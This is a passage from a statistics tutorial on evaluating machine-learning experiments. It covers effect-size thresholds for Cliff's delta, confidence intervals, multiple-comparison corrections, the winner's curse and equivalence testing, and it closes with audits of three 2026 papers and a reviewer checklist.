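where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below z standard deviations above its mean. This gives deltas of 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43 for Cohen's three values. The thresholds that Heltweg and colleagues take from Vargha and Delaney, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 for A, correspond to deltas of 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42 and agree with this conversion except for rounding.

The common cut-offs are therefore stricter than Cohen's. For normal data, deltas of 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 correspond to d values of about 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90. The error also affects conversions in the other direction. In an example about teachers' ratings at two schools, Meissel and Yao convert a delta of 0.12 to a d of 0.16 and compare it with the d of 0.31 calculated directly from the ratings. They attribute the gap of 0.15 to the ratings not being normal. The correct conversion gives a d of about 0.21, so the conversion error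 accounts for about a third of that gap.

Scharrenberg and Sun use a third convention, applying Cohen's cut-offs for d (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) directly to delta. So the same delta can receive a different label under each convention.

| Convention | Small from | Medium from | Large from | Label for δ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | 0.147 | 0.33 | 0.474 | Medium |
| Vargha and Delaney, converted from A | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.42 | Large |
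| Scharrenberg and Sun | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Small |

None of these has a strong justification. Cohen wrote that the original values had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition" and invited researchers to avoid them if possible. When accuracies fall in two clusters, the labels can be very misleading about whether a difference matters. If a recipe used to fail in 14% of runs and now never fails, while its successful runs are as accurate as before, delta is 0.14. The usual label would be "negligible", but the change would matter a great deal to anyone who can train only once.

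The labels do the most harm when they become part of a decision rule. In *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2021) compared ways of choosing a few test images that would rank many models correctly. They ran each method 50 times and counted a win only if the rank-sum test gave p < 0.05 and delta was above 0.147. Requiring a minimum effect is sensible, but with 50 runs per method the rank-sum test is only significant if delta is above about 0.23, so the delta condition never excluded anything. It starts to matter with about 120 runs per method.

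### How uncertain a delta is

With few runs, delta is very noisy. If two recipes are identical and each has three seeds, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six ranks between them, assuming no ties. In eight of these, delta is at least 0.474 in absolute value, so a researcher would find a "large" effect 40% of the time when there is none. With five seeds per recipe, this happens 22% of the time, and with ten, about 8%.

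With three seeds per variant, even a delta of 1 isn't significant, because the exact rank-sum p-value can't fall below 0.10. With five, the p-value is below 0.05 only if delta is at least 0.84. A paper that reports a large delta from three or five seeds also needs to give an interval.

#### Cliff's interval

Cliff derived a standard error for delta that, unlike the rank-sum test's, doesn't assume the two groups have the same distribution. Calculating it for two groups of n runs each takes four steps.

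1. For every run of the new variant, calculate dᵢ, the share of baseline runs it beats minus the share it loses to. In Example 2, dᵢ is +1 for the run at 99% and −0.8 for the run at 0%.
2. For every baseline run, calculate dⱼ, the share of new runs that beat it minus the share that lose to it.
3. For every cross-pair, write dᵢⱼ as +1 for a win of the new variant, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.
4. Combine them into the variance

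s² = (n²Σ(dᵢ − δ)² + n²Σ(dⱼ − δ)² − ΣΣ(dᵢⱼ − δ)²) / (n²(n − 1)²).

For Example 2, this is (324.1 + 298.1 − 87.7)/8,100 = 0.066, so the standard error is 0.26. The simplest 95% interval is δ ± 1.96s, or −0.27 to +0.73. Feng and Cliff recommend an asymmetric interval instead, because delta varies less when its true value is close to 1 or −1. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(δ − δ³ ± z s √((1 − δ²)² + z²s²)) / (1 − δ² + z²s²).

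For Example 2, that gives −0.27 to +0.63. The data are compatible with the new recipe being much better, no different or somewhat worse.

Feng and Cliff tested the asymmetric interval in simulations with 10 or 30 scores per group and 2,000 repetitions per condition. When the true delta was 0.7 or less, the interval nearly always contained it in at least 93% of repetitions. Coverage was lowest, at 86%, with a true delta of 0.82 and groups of 10 and 30. Welch's t-interval for the mean difference had about as low coverage on some lopsided data. The test based on the asymmetric interval had a Type I error rate of at most 5%, and was often too conservative with ten scores per group.

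None of their simulated distributions had two clusters, however. They were normal or skewed, and those for scores between fixed limits had at most one peak. This matters because, according to Feng and Cliff, delta's variance is largest when one group is bimodal and all the other group's scores fall between its two clusters. This is the case described earlier in which the rank-sum test gives too many false positives. Cliff's standard error accounts for the extra variation, but it is unreliable with only a handful of runs, because the proportion of runs in each cluster is then uncertain.

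#### When one variant wins every pair

If delta is 1, all the dᵢ and dⱼ are 1 too, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. For this case, Feng and Cliff use the largest variance that delta can have, which gives a lower limit of

(n − z²)/(n + z²),

where n is the size of the smaller group. With three seeds per variant, the interval runs from −0.12 to 1. With four, the lower limit is 0.02, and with ten it is 0.45. This agrees well with the exact rank-sum test, which needs at least four seeds per variant to reach p < 0.05.

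Kitchenham and Madeyski treat the same problem differently. They discuss data on seven teams of software reviewers, in which all three teams in one group scored higher than all four in the other, so delta was 1. One common program gave an interval for delta of −0.054 to 1. When they changed one score to create one tie between the groups, delta fell to 0.92, but the interval became 0.313 to 0.993. This interval excluded zero, so the weaker result appeared significant. They solved this by using 0.313 as the lower limit for complete separation.

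This makes the two intervals consistent, but probably in the wrong direction. An exact rank-sum test gives p = 0.057 for complete separation and p = 0.086 for the version with a tie. Neither is significant at the 5% level, so the narrow interval is the one that needs correcting.

#### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap is a common alternative. For Example 2, it gives an interval for delta of about −0.3 to +0.7. *The Dice Roll Method* uses a version called the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, which adjusts the two cut-off points for bias and skew in the resampled values. No version helps when one variant wins every pair, because every resample then also has a delta of 1.

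The resampling should follow the unit of analysis. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares AI models on 30 scenarios, with an AI judge scoring each answer several times. The resampling redraws whole scenarios and averages the judge's repeated scores within each one before computing delta, so that repeated scores don't count as independent observations.

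When scores are paired by task, the program should resample tasks and keep both variants' scores for each task drawn. In Example 1, this makes the interval for delta less than a third as wide as drawing tasks separately for each variant, because differences in task difficulty no longer count as noise. But the interval is still for delta, which ignores the pairing, so it is better to use the same resampling to compute an interval for the rank-biserial correlation or the gain in points.

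### Requiring a minimum probability of winning

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) proposes using an effect size of this kind to decide whether a new method is better. It estimates P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A beats a run of method B, from pairs of runs, one of each method. The runs should vary everything that could plausibly differ, such as the data split and the random starting weights, not just one seed. The paper then computes a bootstrap interval for this probability and compares it with 0.5, which means no difference, and with a threshold for a meaningful difference, suggested to be 0.75.

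- If the interval's lower end is at or below 0.5, the result is not significant.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 but the upper end is at or below 0.75, the difference is significant but too small to matter.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75, the difference is significant and meaningful.

Without ties, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a delta of 0.5. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 pairs of runs are enough to detect a true probability of 0.75 with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 5% risk of missing the difference. In Example 2, the probability is 0.615, and Cliff's interval converts to a range from 0.37 to 0.82, which includes 0.5, so the result is not significant.

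This rule is much better than picking the model with the higher average. It makes the researcher state in advance what counts as a meaningful improvement, and the number is easy to explain. It can also identify a difference that is real but unimportant, which a p-value alone can't do.

But the probability of winning, like delta, does not depend on the size of the gain. A gain of 0.2 points on Picard's image classifiers would give a probability of 0.76 and pass the 0.75 threshold. If a baseline succeeds in 60% of runs and a new recipe always succeeds, with equally accurate successful runs, the new recipe beats the 40% of baseline runs that fail and wins half of the comparisons with the rest. Its probability of winning is therefore 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70, which is below the threshold even though the recipe eliminates every failure. A minimum gap in success rates is a better criterion when runs form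 two clusters. When they form one, a minimum gain in percentage points is easier to justify than a probability of 0.75.

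## Comparing many variants and writing up the result

Most papers compare several variants, and each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If all the variants are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of m p-values falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40% for 10 comparisons and 58% for 17.

### Correcting for several comparisons

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, compares every p-value with 0.05/m instead of 0.05. Williams notes that it works even when the tests are related to each other. Sture Holm's procedure from 1979 gives the same protection and never finds fewer significant results:

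1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff. That one and all larger ones are not significant.

To see why this works, suppose that k of the m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has rejected at most m − k others, so the cutoff is at most 0.05/k. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the k true hypotheses to have a p-value at or below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

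With 17 comparisons, as in Lee and colleagues' study of Reddit comments, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0029 for any result to be significant. A two-sided signed-rank test on nine non-zero pairs can't give a p-value below 0.0039, so at least one comparison needs ten or more non-zero pairs.

Chandrahas also built a weaker correction, false discovery rate control, into evalci. Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, while the usual false discovery rate method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It compares the i-th smallest of the m p-values with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value at or below its cutoff, and calls that one and all smaller ones significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones.

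Suppose a researcher compares five new variants with a baseline and gets these p-values:

| p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure stops at 0.020 and leaves two significant results, while Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. Holm suits a paper whose conclusion would be wrong if any one of its claims were false. Controlling the false discovery rate, as Benjamini-Hochberg does, suits a search through many candidates that the researcher will test again anyway.

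Chandrahas used evalci to reanalyse the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B's 1.0-point lead over Nemotron-4 340B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.3-point lead over Llama 3 8B.

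All three had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. An adjusted p-value is the original multiplied by the number of hypotheses remaining in the sorted list, or the previous adjusted p-value if that is larger, so consecutive values can be equal.

The published accuracies imply unadjusted p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 for the three gaps that were not significant, so all eight would be significant without a correction or with Benjamini-Hochberg. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies, so the test had to treat the models' answers as unrelated. A paired test on the individual answers would be more sensitive and might well have found some of the three gaps significant.

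A researcher can also reduce the number of comparisons by choosing one reference model beforehand and comparing every other model with it, as Williams recommends. For nine models, this means eight comparisons instead of 36.

### Picking the winner before the test

A correction only helps if the researcher counts every comparison that could have become the main result. Often the researcher looks at all the scores, picks the best variant and tests only that one. If ten variants are no better than the baseline and the comparisons are independent, the best of them will look significantly better about 22% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a two-sided test of a single variant chosen in advance.

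Selection also inflates the gain itself. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, calls this the winner's curse: the option with the highest estimate has usually been lucky as well as good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement,

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal curve. For ten candidates κ is 1.54. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and half of the variance is noise, the winner's gain is about 1.5 points too high. Any error that all the candidates share, such as an unlucky run of the baseline, comes on top.

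A single candidate can have the same problem if the researcher keeps it only when it looks good. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by one point, and the measurement has a standard error of one point. The researcher will measure a gain 16% of the time, and those measurements will be 1.5 points too high on average.

Picking the best seed is even more misleading when accuracies are clustered. A recipe that succeeds in 40% of runs has at least one success among five seeds 92% of the time, so its best seed nearly always looks excellent. Choosing the summary statistic after seeing the results is just as risky. In Example 1, a researcher who did this could report a "median improvement" of either 1.5 or 29 points.

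The cleanest remedy is to choose the variant on one set of runs and test it on new ones. If the new runs would take too much compute, the researcher can correct the p-value for every variant tried, including those left out of the paper, but the estimated gain will still be too high.

### When "not significant" is not "equal"

A large p-value can mean that two variants are nearly equal, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that shrinking a model loses almost no accuracy, and notes that a small enough test will never find a loss. Its preregistered plan rules out treating a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

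Williams gives an example of two classifiers that detect whether a mouse is visible on video. The t-test gave p = 0.38 and the effect size was "negligible". But the probability that the classifiers were practically equivalent was only 66%, and there was a 33% chance that one was better by more than the margin for practical equivalence. Williams concluded that the data were inconclusive.

#### Two one-sided tests

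To claim equality, the researcher has to reverse the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes that the true difference is at least as large as some margin δ, and the data have to reject it. The usual procedure is the two one-sided tests, or TOST:

1. Before the experiment, fix δ, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −δ, at the 5% level.
3. Test whether it is below +δ, at the 5% level.
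4. Claim equivalence only if both tests are significant. The p-value is the larger of the two.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies this to training runs with Welch's t-test, and notes that the two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

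In Example 1, the 90% interval for the mean gain runs from −2.4 to +13.4 points. A researcher who had chosen a margin of 2 or 5 points could not claim that A and B are equal, and p = 0.20 doesn't show that they differ either.

Unstable training makes it very hard to show that two variants are equal. If they really are equal, each needs about 17 × (σ/δ)² runs for an 80% chance of passing the test, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the margin. For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues reran, σ is 1.5 points, so a margin of 2 points takes ten runs per agent. In Example 2, σ is about 49 points, so a margin of 5 points would take over 1,600 training runs per variant.

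Researchers must set the equivalence margin before comparing the models, because the result can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the test loss of language models that differ in how they route text to their sub-networks. With a margin of 0.02, five of ten pairs were equivalent. With a margin of 0.03, all ten were. Changing only the random seed of one design shifted its loss by 0.013, so a margin of 0.02 is not much wider than the difference between two runs of the same design.

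*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 points in advance and repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7. It tests all 28 pairs among eight models with near-perfect scores. The 28 comparisons need no correction if the claim is that all eight models are equivalent, because every pair has to pass. They would need one if the claim covered only the pairs that happened to pass.

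Another option is to report the tightest margin that the data support, instead of choosing one, and let readers decide whether it is small enough, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For Example 1 that margin is 13.4 points.

#### The region of practical equivalence

Williams prefers a Bayesian version, which gives the probability that the true difference lies within a region of practical equivalence, a margin like the one in the Bayesian signed-rank test described earlier. Williams calls two models equivalent, or one better than the other, only if the probability of that conclusion is at least 95%.

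A region of one percentage point either way is a common choice for accuracy, but Williams notes that a point is worth more near 100%. Going from 95% to 96% removes 20% of the errors, while going from 75% to 76% removes only 4%. For scores without an obvious scale, Williams uses a tenth of the standard deviation of the paired differences.

With a region of practical equivalence of one point, Williams's Bayesian t-test on Example 1 gives an 84% probability that B is better, 8% that the variants are equivalent and 8% that A is better. This does not settle whether B is better. The percentages are also rough, because the test assumes normal differences and task 7 clearly violates that assumption.

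### A results paragraph for Example 1

Neumann, Plastino and colleagues, in *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, reviewed all 69 articles that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2017. Seventeen used a classification method, and nine of those ran a significance test. None of the nine reported an effect size, and four omitted the p-values.

They recommend reporting an effect size and the power of the test. Reporting an effect size is good advice, but they calculate power from the observed difference. Power calculated this way adds little to the p-value, because a result with p = 0.05 always has a power of about 50%, and larger p-values always have less. A confidence interval is more useful.

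Here is how a paper could report Example 1:

> Baseline A and variant B each have one training run on each of twelve tasks. Mean accuracy is 37.25% for A and 42.75% for B, a gain of 5.5 points (95% bootstrap interval over tasks, −0.5 to +15). B is better on seven tasks, worse on two and tied on three, where both score 0%. Task 7 accounts for 52 points of B's total net gain of 66, and without it the mean gain is 1.3 points. The median paired difference is +1.5 points, and the Hodges-Lehmann estimate is +2.25 (96% interval, −1 to +6.5). A two-sided exact signed-rank test on the nine non-zero differences gives p = 0.20, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.51. These data are not enough to tell whether B is better than A on tasks of this kind. With one run per task, the gain on task 7 could be due to a lucky seed.

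A real paper would add the software's name and version, a plot of the twelve differences and the full table. The paragraph leaves out Cliff's delta because the scores are paired, and it doesn't compare the medians of the two columns.

Another researcher could write this about the same table:

> Variant B raises median accuracy across twelve benchmarks from 7.5% to 36.5%, nearly five times the baseline.

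Both numbers are correct, but the gap between them comes from tasks 6 and 7 alone, and a reader can't tell that from the sentence. The warning signs are that the win and loss counts are missing and that the medians could lie between two clusters.

Example 1 has a mean gain of 5.5 points, a 29-point gap between medians, p = 0.20 and a delta of 0.09. When figures like these seem to contradict each other, looking at them together usually suggests why.

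| What the paper reports | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Medians far apart, means close | The middle score moved from one cluster to the other | Number of successes |
| Large mean gain, median difference near zero | A few tasks supply most of the gain | The gain without the largest difference |
| Small p, tiny gain | Very consistent gains, or very many observations | The gain in points against a margin |
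| Large p, large gain | Few observations or a large spread | The confidence interval |
| Small p from a paired test, delta near zero | Tasks differ much more than the variants do | Wins, losses and the rank-biserial correlation |
| Higher mean for one variant, signed-rank test in favour of the other | Many small gains and a few large losses | A plot of the differences |

Three of these apply to Example 1: the medians, the dominance of one task, and the large p-value. A reader may conclude that B won more often than it lost and that the evidence is too weak to say more.

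### Auditing three papers from 2026

The same checks work on published papers. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova et al., 2026) introduced TabLens, a benchmark for classifying table rows. One of the paper's questions was whether language models do better than guessing when they see no labelled examples.

In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied programs that learn from past software changes to predict whether a new one introduces a security hole. They compared 16 ways of labelling which past changes were harmful.

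In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a model that names pictures, to try to reproduce the mistakes of 278 people with aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke.

| | Grushina and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Median lead over guessing | Mean score for each way of labelling | Share of patients matched by the best of 50 seeds |
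| Unit | Dataset (24), after averaging runs | Program and software project, sometimes also inspection budget | Patient (278) |
| Test | One-sided signed-rank, Holm over five models | Signed-rank, no correction described | Signed-rank, best seed against median seed |
| Effect size | Rank-biserial correlation | Cliff's delta | Gap in the share matched |

#### TabLens

The design is close to ideal. It treats each dataset as the unit of analysis, averages repeated runs before the test, applies Holm's procedure across the five models, and uses an effect size that matches the test.

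Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and the problem is that the researchers replace any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC. They do this because a ranking that is reliably reversed can be flipped, but it also means that no dataset can show a loss against 0.5. A model that guesses at random would score slightly above 0.5 on all 24 datasets, giving a one-sided p-value of 1/2²⁴, or 0.00000006, and a rank-biserial correlation of exactly 1.

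Flipping a ranking also requires labels to show that it is upside down, and the experiment is about users who have none. The models probably do beat guessing. Their average AUCs on these datasets range from 0.61 to 0.73, and on a test set of 300 rows flipping would raise a guessing model's AUC only to about 0.53. But that evidence comes from the averages, not the test. Running the same test on the original AUCs would fix the problem.

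#### Vulnerability prediction

Tran and colleagues chose the signed-rank test because their scores were not normally distributed, which, as explained earlier, is a poor reason. They then picked the best labelling method for each of three jobs and tested it against the other 15, counting every p-value below 0.05 as a win.

For finding the dangerous lines within a change, the paper reports seven wins. Each of these comparisons has six pairs, and the paper gives p = 0.0156 for winning all six. That is the one-sided value, 1/64, although the paper doesn't mention one-sided tests. With 15 comparisons, Holm's procedure requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0033. Six pairs can't produce a p-value that small, so none of the seven wins is significant after the correction.

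For classifying whole changes, they report nine wins, eight with twelve pairs and one with only six. The six-pair comparison covers only the Linux kernel, because the other project, OpenSSL, has no manual labels for harmful changes. Holm's procedure leaves two of the nine wins significant, or one with two-sided tests. Even that is too lenient, because they chose the winner from the same data. Any of the 16 methods could have won, so the correction should cover all 120 pairs of methods. The cutoff for the smallest p-value is then 0.0004, which a two-sided test on twelve pairs can't reach because its lowest possible p-value is 0.0005.

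The third task is ranking changes so that developers inspect the riskiest first, and they report winning eleven comparisons. Eight of these have 60 pairs, and the three that cover only the Linux kernel have 30, because each program counts once for each of five inspection budgets, from 5% to 20% of all changes. A change in the top 5% is also in the top 20%, so a program's five results are largely the same evidence. They also describe automatic labels as "statistically comparable" to manual ones based on p = 0.068.

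Cliff's delta also causes problems because it ignores the pairing. In one comparison the best method won all six pairs, but delta was 0.22, which the paper labels "small". The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation would have been 1. The paper also says that a positive delta favours automatic labels, but in its first table the positive values go with higher averages for manual labels.

Some of the findings are still plausible. Labelling changes by keywords alone gave the lowest average in both classification and ranking. But the order of the better methods is unsettled, and in classification the choice among them matters little, because even the best average was 0.051 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

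#### Aphasia

Yang and colleagues tried 4,000 noise settings with 50 seeds each. For every patient, they picked the setting whose best seed came closest to that patient's mistakes. They counted a match as good if at least six of seven response categories agreed within the variation expected when a person repeats the test. The best seed gave a good match for 97.8% of patients, compared with 55.8% for the median seed at the same setting.

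They then ran a signed-rank test on the two sets of scores and got p < 10⁻¹⁰. A median can never exceed the maximum of the same 50 numbers, so every non-zero difference had to have the same sign, whatever the model did. The p-value is therefore meaningless, though harmless, because Yang and colleagues say that this pattern is expected.

The choice of the maximum matters much more. The abstract gives the 97.8% but not the 55.8%. In one of their main tests, they compare the 97.8%, the best of up to 200,000 attempts per patient, with the 13.4% from a single random attempt, and almost any large search would pass that test.

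They also report a fairer comparison, with five attempts on each side. Drawing from the model's real outputs matched 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for artificial outputs with similar overall frequencies. This modestly supports their claim. To show that a setting suits a patient, they could pick it using 25 seeds and report how often it matches the patient on the other 25.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

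| The author should | The reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| State whether the claim is about trained models, a recipe on one task or a recipe across tasks | Does the sample size count items, runs or tasks, to match the claim? |
| Fix the threshold, test, margin and list of comparisons before the final runs | How many variants, seeds and metrics did the authors try, and when did they pick the winner? |
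| Plot every score and every paired difference | Does the reported average or median lie where there are no scores? |
| Give the gain in points with an interval, and the success rate if runs form clusters | Is a "median improvement" the difference of medians or the median difference? Does one task supply most of the gain? |
| Name the test, whether it is one-sided, the rule for zeros, and the software version | Is the p-value possible with this number of non-zero pairs? |
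| Use an effect size that fits the test, and say which variant a positive value favours | Does a paired test come with an unpaired delta? |
| Correct for every comparison made | Is the smallest p-value still below 0.05 after multiplying it by the number of comparisons? |
| Support claims of equality with a margin | Does "comparable" mean only that p was above 0.05? |
| Make sure the difference could have gone either way | Could a variant with no real advantage have produced a loss? |
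| Publish the score of every variant, task and seed | Can someone else recompute the result? |
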